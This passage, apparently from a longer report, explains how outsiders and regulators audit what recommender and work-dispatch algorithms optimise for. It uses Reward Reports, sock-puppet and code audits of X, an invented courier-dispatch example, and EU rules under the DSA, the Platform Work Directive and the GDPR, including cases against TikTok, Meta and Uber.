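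Gilbert and colleagues designed the Reward Report to cover choices like that number. The report documents what a system optimises. Staff start it before launch and revise it as people respond to the system. The table contains a short Reward Report for the invented courier service described earlier. The service gives each order to the courier with the lowest total of minutes to delivery plus 15 times the chance of refusal.

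| Part | What it asks | Entry for the courier service |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom can people contact? | The operations team, since 3 March; a named manager answers questions |
| Optimisation intent | What is the system for? Which metrics are in the objective, which do staff use for tuning, and which do they only watch? How has it failed before? | Fast delivery with few refused offers. In the formula: minutes and chance of refusal. For tuning: orders per hour. Watched: unpaid waiting, by district. Known failure: couriers accept bad orders to protect their record |
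| Institutional interface | Whose role does it take over, whom does it affect, and how can they contest a decision? | It replaces two dispatchers and affects couriers, customers and restaurants. Couriers can see their refusal rate and ask for a review |
| Implementation | How did the builders arrive at the reward, and what might the measurements miss? | Managers estimate that a refusal delays an order by 15 minutes. The app doesn't record reasons for refusals |
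| Evaluation | How did staff test it, and do the tests apply to real use? | A simulation on last year's orders, in which couriers couldn't change their behaviour |
| System maintenance | When will staff review it, what triggers an earlier review, and what has changed? | Every quarter, or when waiting in any district passes 30 minutes an hour, or when 50 couriers ask |

The last part includes a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues call the key difference from other documentation for machine learning. After the service finds a harm, an entry might read:

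> 9 June. In May, couriers in the hill district spent 34 minutes of every hour waiting, compared with 19 elsewhere. They refuse 40% of offers. We asked 50 of them why, and 36 named the unpaid ride back from deliveries across the river. The formula counted these refusals as unreliability and sent the couriers fewer offers of every kind. We have cut the multiplier from 15 to 8. We considered paying for the ride back, but it cost too much. We expect deliveries to take half a minute longer on average and will check both figures on 7 July.

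The change reverses the result of the earlier example. Courier A, at 24 minutes with a 10% chance of refusal, now scores 24.8, and courier B, at 21 minutes with a 40% chance, scores 24.2 and gets the order.

The entry also records an option that the company rejected. In their earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues ask designers to document rejected options. They call the reports "design receipts", which people harmed by a system could use in court. This possible use is a good reason to keep such records, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to make them vague, and the format includes no check on whether an entry is true.

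Gilbert and colleagues don't name any company that has adopted the format for its own products. They wrote their main example themselves, a report on Meta's 2022 chatbot BlenderBot 3, using Meta's published material and help from its staff. The report includes questions that a model card would not, such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its release.

### Inferring an objective from outside

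Outsiders usually have to work from what a system shows people. The simplest method is *scraping*, in which a program saves whatever a service displays. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) scraped Reddit's r/popular, a public feed of trending posts, for 11 months. Researchers can use such records to compare each post's position with its age, votes and comments, and estimate what the ranking favours. Scraping is much less informative when every user gets a different feed.

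To audit personalised feeds, researchers often use *sock puppets*, accounts run by a program that imitates a user. *AutoLike* (2025) explains that researchers give each puppet a set of interests by automating its likes, viewing and searches, then observe what the platform recommends. Because the researchers control each puppet's actions, they can give two accounts the same history except for one action. If the feeds then differ, that action is probably the cause, provided the researchers repeat the test often enough to rule out chance.

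A test with puppet accounts shows which actions the system uses as inputs, but these may differ from the reactions that its objective rewards. Suppose a puppet account watches cooking videos to the end and is then shown more of them. The platform might be maximising viewing time, return visits or favourable survey answers, because past viewing helps to predict all three. To tell these objectives apart, researchers would need the platform's predictions of how each candidate video would affect each outcome, which platforms rarely disclose.

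Puppets also behave less like people than their designers hope. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies after three years, an effort that took about nine person-months. The results had changed considerably, and watching a video now had the strongest effect on later recommendations. The researchers then examined TikTok's data on the accounts and found that its recommender may have ignored explicit actions, such as likes, in some tests. A puppet's likes might therefore seem to have no effect even if real users' likes matter.

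Newer puppets use language models to choose their actions. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) takes each puppet's character from survey data and compares results within each character. This should cancel out the model's own biases, but only if they affect both sides of a comparison equally.

*Data donation* uses records from real people. AutoLike cites a study in which 347 TikTok users donated data showing how often they pressed Like and how much of each video they watched. Such records show what happens in ordinary use, but they don't show how much of the football in a donor's feed is due to the donor's taste and how much to the ranking. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter made visible, therefore presents its results as a description of users' experience, not as a strict test of the algorithm's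 effects.

Donors may also differ from other users. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* points out that researchers can't draw a representative sample without knowing who a platform's users are, and only the platforms know that. It concludes that the companies often carry out the best audits. In 2021 Twitter published a randomised experiment on several million users, which found that its timeline favoured right-wing parties in six of seven countries, the exception being Germany.

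Outsiders can run randomised experiments with browser extensions, as researchers did when they moved hostile posts down people's X feeds. These experiments can establish how a different ranking affects people, but they reveal less about the platform's own objective because the extension acts after the platform has chosen its posts. Researchers can also use an extension to compare a platform's selection with a newest-first list, and in this way they found that Twitter's ranking selected angrier tweets. That comparison shows what the ranking favours, but not whether the cause is a large weight on replies, a badly calibrated prediction or a rule applied afterwards.

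With all these methods, small errors in handling the data can change the conclusion. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) audits AI recommendations of restaurants, cafés and bars. At first, a venue's presence with a third-party data provider seemed to raise its odds of a recommendation by 70%. After the researchers corrected mistakes in matching venues' names, the same underlying data gave an estimate of 16% lower odds, which was not a significant effect.

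### Workers who pool their records

One courier's log shows which offers she received and how long she waited, but not who got the other orders. If several couriers combine their logs, they can find moments when two of them were free and the app offered an order to only one. The British Uber drivers whose records showed longer waits had pooled their data, but researchers used it to study pay, not to reconstruct Uber's formula.

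Suppose couriers suspect that the app adds the delivery time to c times the refusal rate, for some constant c, and picks the courier with the lowest total. They find three useful cases.

| Courier who got the order | Courier who didn't | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes, refuses 10% | 21 minutes, refuses 40% | c is above 10 |
| 20 minutes, refuses 35% | 26 minutes, refuses 5% | c is below 20 |
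| 22 minutes, refuses 20% | 19 minutes, refuses 45% | c is above 12 |

In the first case, 24 + 0.1c must be less than 21 + 0.4c, so c is greater than 10. Together, the three cases put c between 12 and 20, which fits the true value of 15. If a fourth case required c to be below 8, the couriers would know they had misjudged the formula or it contained another factor, such as customer ratings.

The inference can be wrong even when the cases agree. The app uses its own predictions of delivery time and refusal, which may differ from the couriers' estimates. If it matches orders in batches, it may also have passed over the closer courier in order to assign him another order. Many cases would reduce the effect of random errors in the estimates, but not the effect of a wrong assumption about how the app matches orders.

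Couriers can test a company's claim without recovering the whole formula. If the company says refusals don't count, then c, the weight on refusals, should be zero, and the second courier should have got the first order. A single exception could be an accident, but several hundred would need an explanation. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) distinguishes tests of a stated property from broader investigations, which often involve building a *surrogate*, a model that imitates the hidden algorithm. It finds that tests of a stated property are better suited to prosecution but need care because they use real users' data.

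### Reading X's code

An audit of source code can show how a system turns its predictions into a ranking, but such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly. That audit examined how open-source mobile news apps filter, sort and rank stories, and did not target a recommender system. Bekavac and Mayer's own audit covers the code that X published in September 2025. It does not cover the rewritten system that X published in a separate repository in January 2026, or the weights X added to that repository in August.

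The 2025 release contains about 615,000 lines of code. Reading it from beginning to end would be impractical, so Bekavac and Mayer used what they call a backwards walk. They listed the parts that X described in its announcements as active or recently changed. They then followed each decision back from the code that assembles the user's timeline to the models and data behind it. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references and checked every claim against a fixed version of the code.

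At each step, they checked that the part was *reachable*, meaning the running feed could call it. X had rebuilt the "For You" feed but left old code in place, including three complete pipelines from 2023. These old files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release doesn't define. An auditor who skipped the check might have reported those settings as secrets, or accused X of still running filters against posts from "competitor" accounts.

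Bekavac and Mayer then sorted the reachable parts into four classes.

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The discount for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A call to a model or service that X keeps private | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
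| IV. Opaque | Little more than a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

They illustrate the classes by tracing how the system scores a paying subscriber's reply for a viewer who doesn't follow him. The code shows that the reply must be less than 48 hours old (class I). A model called Navi then predicts 15 possible reactions, but the release doesn't contain the model (class III). The score is a weighted sum of those predictions, with weights set elsewhere (class II). The system multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56% of it, unless X has changed these default values.

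The release contains 30 ranking weights, all with a default of 0.0. If X used these defaults, every post would get a weighted sum of zero, so the live system must get its values from somewhere else. The code limits each weight to a range. The weight for reports must lie between −20,000 and 0, so a predicted report can't raise a post's score. For 22 of the 30 weights, however, the range is −10,000 to 10,000, so readers can't tell from it whether the reaction counts for or against a post.

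The missing production values are one of 13 *dead ends*, places where running code depends on something the release omits. Others include both ranking models, the switches that turn parts of the system on or off, and a video product that supplies a carousel in the feed. Because of these gaps, an auditor can't tell which reactions X rewarded in 2025. The audit also found that the 2023 code's explicit boosts for paying subscribers were gone, but subscriber status was now an input to the ranking model. A subscription might therefore still raise a post's score, but nobody outside X can calculate by how much.

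Several gaps in X's release involve Grok, the company's language model. When X turns on this part of the system, Grok attaches 13 annotations to each post, including whether it is spam, low quality or "slop". The release names these labels but omits their criteria, even though the code can remove posts based on some of them. Bekavac and Mayer warn against trusting a label's name. In files that a third party says came from Muse, Meta's AI agent, they found a "safety blocklist" that included the BBC, the New York Times and the Associated Press.

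Another annotation records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, the annotation is used only to track metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and the audit found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code can log how many posts of each leaning a particular user saw, and the release doesn't show whether an unpublished service uses those logs.

Publishing Grok's instructions would let auditors see how it is supposed to judge posts, but they still might not be able to reproduce a past decision, because a language model can label the same post differently on a second run. Auditors would also need the labels originally generated, which X stores.

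The audit shows what the 2025 code could do, but not what X's servers were doing. X might have run different code or used different settings for different groups of users. Bekavac and Mayer therefore treat the dead ends as a list of documents to request, and recommend combining code audits with observations of the live feed. For example, auditors could use sock puppet accounts to test whether new users see a politically skewed timeline. If they do, the code could help auditors work out whether the skew comes from the selection of candidate posts, the weights or a special list.

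### Whether audits change anything

DeVrio and Widder argued in 2026 that audits document harms people already know about, while outsiders do the work and the audited firm keeps the power to act. Bekavac and Mayer cite this critique and accept that it applies to their own audit, which was possible only because X chose to publish its code. The AI Now Institute adds that audits place the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources and draw attention away from structural remedies. That burden can be large. Repeating the TikTok studies, for example, took nine person-months.

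An audit can also lend credibility to an inadequate system, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) discusses as "audit washing". It cites research on New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, and reports that an audit can satisfy the law without fully assessing bias. *Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts) describes how managers can use a completed audit as proof that they took proper care, which makes further complaints easier to dismiss.

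Such abuse is easier because people use "audit" to mean very different things. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, it can mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. A courier company could "audit" its dispatch program by confirming that the code correctly adds 15 times the chance of refusal, without asking whether 15 is fair.

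Some audits have had consequences. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how users noticed in 2020 that Twitter's automatic image cropping often favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter published the algorithm, invited outsiders to look for biases and stopped using it for most previews. In the Netherlands, external audits showed that an algorithm used to select students for checks on their grants had a discriminatory effect, and affected students gained recourse. Neither case shows that an audit can force an unwilling company to change, because in both, someone with the power to act on the findings was willing to do so.

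An audit that identifies a cause is less open to the criticism that it repeats what everyone knows. Drivers may know that they wait longer than before, but a regulator can act more easily if records show that a particular change to the formula contributed. Bekavac and Mayer make a similar case for code audits. They argue that the American and European laws protecting platforms from some liability for what users post don't cover a platform's own design decisions. The US Supreme Court has declined to decide whether the American protection covers algorithmic recommendations.

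Some researchers consider it insufficient to study a system only from outside. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms, defends the practice in *black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. She argues that auditors should test whether an algorithm harms people and leave repairs to engineers, since an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a reason to find fixable ones. Her approach works well for checking whether a dispatch program gives some couriers less work, but checking whether the company is pursuing the objective it claims to pursue will usually require internal records.

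### What an auditor needs at least

Auditing an objective requires the weights, the definitions of the targets, the history of experiments and the rules for launching a new version. A complete Reward Report would contain much of this. Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish all of it. For example, spammers could use a spam filter's exact thresholds to evade it. But companies could show these records to an auditor in confidence. Outsiders' legal rights to demand them vary from place to place.

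Weights should come with dates, the groups of users they applied to, and typical values of the predictions they multiply. Without the typical values, an auditor could overestimate the effect of a large weight on a rare reaction, such as copying a link on X. The auditor also needs any adjustments that the program makes after adding up the weighted predictions.

*Target definitions* state which recorded outcome each model predicts and over what period. The American health-care model predicted costs instead of need. A target closer to need would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026). An auditor who knew only that the model produced a "risk score" could have checked its accuracy without discovering this difference. When a language model produces labels,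 the definition includes the model's instructions and a sample of its answers.

The *experiment history* lists what the company tested, for how long, on whom and with what results, including tests that staff stopped early. It can show whether the company had found a harm before outsiders complained. It also gives auditors randomised comparisons they couldn't run themselves, though these miss the same kinds of effects as any A/B test.

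*Launch rules* are the conditions a new version must meet before it replaces the old one. Suppose another courier company tested a lower multiplier for refusals four times in a year. Each time, couriers in outlying districts waited less, but the average delivery took 30 seconds longer. The company rejected all four changes because its rule was to reject any change that slowed deliveries by more than 20 seconds. An auditor who saw only the weights would learn only that the multiplier had stayed at 15 all year.

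## What European law requires platforms to disclose and assess

Outsiders could read X's code only because X chose to publish it. European Union law gives people some rights to an explanation of the systems that rank their posts or assign their work, and it lets regulators demand records that companies would rather keep private. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers feeds and has applied in full since February 2024. The Platform Work Directive covers apps that assign work, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The GDPR applies to both kinds of system whenever they process personal data.

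### The Digital Services Act

| Article | What the platform must do | What this can reveal about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, with the reasons for their relative importance | A description in words |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year and reduce them | What the company reports about harm from its design |
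| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Whether the company meets its duties under the Act |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Very little, though users can compare the two |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Possibly the weights, targets and test results |

Article 27 applies to most online platforms but exempts the smallest companies. The other duties apply only to very large services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Isola, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, 2026).

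Under Article 27, a platform must name the criteria that matter most in deciding what users see. It doesn't have to publish their weights, and the same true description can fit very different ones. Suppose a service scores each video by the seconds it expects a viewer to watch, minus a weight times the chance that she presses "not interested". It expects her to watch a weight-loss video for 40 seconds, with a 30% chance of pressing the button, and a cooking video for 20 seconds, with a 2% chance. With a weight of 30, the weight-loss video ranks higher, at 31 to 19.4, but with a weight of 100, the cooking video does, at 18 to 10. Even at 100, the penalty takes only 2 points off the cooking video's 20. If most videos resemble that one, the company could truthfully write, under either weight, that it considers viewing time and negative feedback and that viewing time usually matters more.

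Companies' published descriptions are about as general as that. Since 2023, Meta has published "system cards" that list the kinds of signals and predictions behind each feed. TikTok tells users that it considers their interactions and information about the video and the user, and that interactions such as time spent watching generally count for more. Neither company gives its weights in these descriptions. X's August 2026 release includes its weights, which is more than Article 27 requires.

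Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her interests. The article doesn't limit what that feed maximises, so it can still rank by engagement, for example by showing everyone in a country the videos most watched there. The Act doesn't require companies to make this feed the default, and on most platforms few users change a default.

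### Risk reports, audits and access to data

Articles 34 and 35 come closer to regulating what a recommender optimises for. A very large platform must consider how the design of its recommender affects several kinds of risk, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

Isola compared the risk reports that Meta and TikTok published between 2023 and 2025. Meta doesn't treat well-being as a separate risk in its Facebook and Instagram reports because it considers well-being relevant to every risk. Isola found no dedicated analysis in those reports of harm from features that drive engagement. TikTok's first report listed ten risks and didn't mention excessive use. In 2024, after the Commission opened an investigation, TikTok added a category for online well-being, with measures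 such as a default screen-time setting of 60 minutes a day for minors.

TikTok's 2025 report also discusses "Concentrated Content", meaning videos that break no rule but may harm someone who watches many of them in a row. TikTok uses "dispersion models" to avoid recommending a series of similar videos. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. If the limit for videos about sadness were one in five, someone who watches 200 videos in an evening could see up to 40 of them, while a limit of one in twenty would reduce that to 10.

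TikTok rated the remaining risk as "Medium", partly because of how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that one can't tell from the removals whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows. TikTok also gave one set of ratings to a broad category that includes extended use and social comparison, so it is hard to tell what part it thinks its recommender plays.

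Article 37 requires platforms to hire auditors, who can examine internal records and give a positive or negative opinion. These auditors could confirm that a company's Article 27 description matches its code. But they assess compliance with the Act, which does not specify how much weight a platform should give a comment or a minute of viewing.

Article 40 may be more useful for studying a recommender's objective. Regulators can require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request unpublished data to study systemic risks. Platforms can ask for changes to requests that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, against X. Computer Weekly puts the fine at £104 million. Part of the case concerned researchers' access to public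 data, a much smaller request than access to ranking weights.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission, which enforces these duties against the largest platforms, published two sets of preliminary findings in 2026 about how TikTok keeps people watching. The findings set out the Commission's case, to which TikTok can reply, and don't establish that TikTok broke the law.

The February findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission therefore treats frequent visits, which a company optimising for retention would normally count as a success,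 as a possible symptom of compulsive use. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November, describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more a user interacts with them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks that TikTok's diversity measures don't reduce repetition enough and that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a recommendation signal, make its controls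 easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

TikTok rejects both sets of findings. It called the February ones "categorically false and entirely meritless", Computer Weekly reports. In November a spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The Commission's investigators had internal data and documents that outside researchers lack, but TikTok has not yet fully responded to their interpretation of that material. The independent study *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* offers some support for the claim about viewing time, since watching a video had the strongest effect on what its test accounts saw next.

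Disabling viewing time as a signal could mean either of two changes. TikTok could stop inferring people's interests from their past viewing but still rank videos by how long it expects them to watch, predicting this from likes and searches. Or it could remove predicted viewing time from the score, which would change the objective itself. Even the second change might have less effect than the Commission hopes. If a company launches whichever formula raises time in the app, its engineers may find weights on likes and shares that produce the same long sessions. To prevent this, the Commission would have to examine how the company chooses which formula to launch, as well as the formula itself.

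If the European Commission makes a final decision against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Computer Weekly reports that TikTok hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. Before making that decision, the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. In a round-up on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described TikTok as preliminarily in breach.

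Meta faces a similar case. In July 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports that the Commission wants recommendations that are "less focused on engagement". That request addresses what the systems optimise for more directly than anything in Article 27, although it leaves Meta to decide what should replace engagement. In February the Commission had also opened proceedings against Shein, an online shop, over risks that include rewarding users' activity with points.

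Such a case can end without a fine. In a separate case about how users report illegal content, Meta promised the Commission changes and got four months to make them, after which the Commission will close that case. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that the case about addictive design continues.

### What the Platform Work Directive gives workers

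By default, the directive treats anyone whose work a platform controls as that platform's employee, and it leaves the company to show that the person is self-employed. Its rules on information about automated systems and on human review also cover people who really are self-employed.

A platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. For systems that make decisions, it must give the main parameters and their relative importance, and explain how a worker's data or behaviour affects the result. The invented courier service would have to disclose that refusals count against a courier. As with Article 27, it could probably do so without giving the multiplier of 15.

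Only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can ask the platform to explain significant decisions and to have a person review them, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must act, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

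The directive also bans some uses of data. According to Human Rights Watch, these include monitoring private conversations, tracking workers when they are off duty and predicting whether they will join a union. Platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. These bans would not have covered Deliveroo's booking order in Italy, which penalised strikers without predicting whether they would join a union. The duty to evaluate equal treatment might have exposed the penalty if someone had compared strikers with other riders.

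A platform must consult workers' representatives before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes one. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites the Deliveroo case as a reason for this rule. Replacing a dispatch program would clearly count as a substantial change, but cutting the multiplier for refusals from 15 to 8 might not, even though it can change who gets the next order. Consultation does not give workers a veto. The right to be consulted belongs to representatives of employees, so couriers whom a court considers self-employed may not benefit.

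One rule limits what platforms may optimise for by barring them from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on employees or endanger their health and safety. A dispatch formula that rewards speed so heavily that couriers run red lights could break this rule even if the company had disclosed every parameter. Someone would still have to show that the formula caused the danger.

### The deadline of 2 December 2026

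Most governments missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by late November. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for the organisation, named the same three countries on 1 December and said that eight others, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

Reports published after the deadline add Lithuania, bringing the count to four countries. The Hungarian news site 444 and Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) both take this count from the Brussels news site EUobserver, so they aren't independent sources for it. Lithuania may have finished late, or the two counts may be based on different criteria. According to 444, Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts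 of the directive.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a courier in a country without a national law implementing it generally can't enforce it against a private company. The Commission can send a late government a formal warning and then take it to the EU Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. The Brussels Times reports that on the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively".

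Laws that are passed late may also be weak. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting to see whether it will. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute is not very alarmed by the delay itself, because several countries have had elections or will soon. Europinione reports that she is more worried about Czechia, where she sees a serious risk that the government will use the new law to reduce protections in other sectors.

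### Uber and Ola drivers in the Amsterdam courts

The GDPR, which applies directly in every member state, already gives drivers some of these rights. It lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain, relied on this right in the Netherlands.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour. It held that Uber's deactivations of some drivers' accounts were automated decisions because its staff played little more than a symbolic part in them. It also required explanations of the systems that assign rides and set fares, so the right to an explanation could cover everyday dispatch as well as dismissal. Ola had to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". The companies argued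 that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold the information.

Two drivers had won the right to an explanation of why Uber deactivated their accounts. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained the deactivations and owed €584,000 in penalties.

The EU Court of Justice clarified the standard in February 2025, in an Austrian case about a credit score. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand, and handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result could help. In the invented courier service, courier B lost an order with a 40% predicted chance of refusal and would have won it with a chance below 30%. He would then know what to change, but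 not why managers think a refusal is worth 15 minutes, and the explanation would give him no say in that number.

*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority (CNIL), reports that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated suspensions. The case began in 2020, when a human rights association complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud, such as unnecessary detours, and drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently.

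*Uber Faces $966-Million Fine For Suspending Drivers Through Automated Systems* (NDTV Profit, drawing on Reuters) dates the incidents to between 2020 and 2022, while *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) gives 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed. It says it never permanently deactivated accounts for low ratings without human review, and that drivers can now challenge suspensions.

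The fine concerns how Uber made and explained these decisions. Uber could meet the regulator's objections by having trained staff review every suspension, and still keep the same fraud score and minimum rating.
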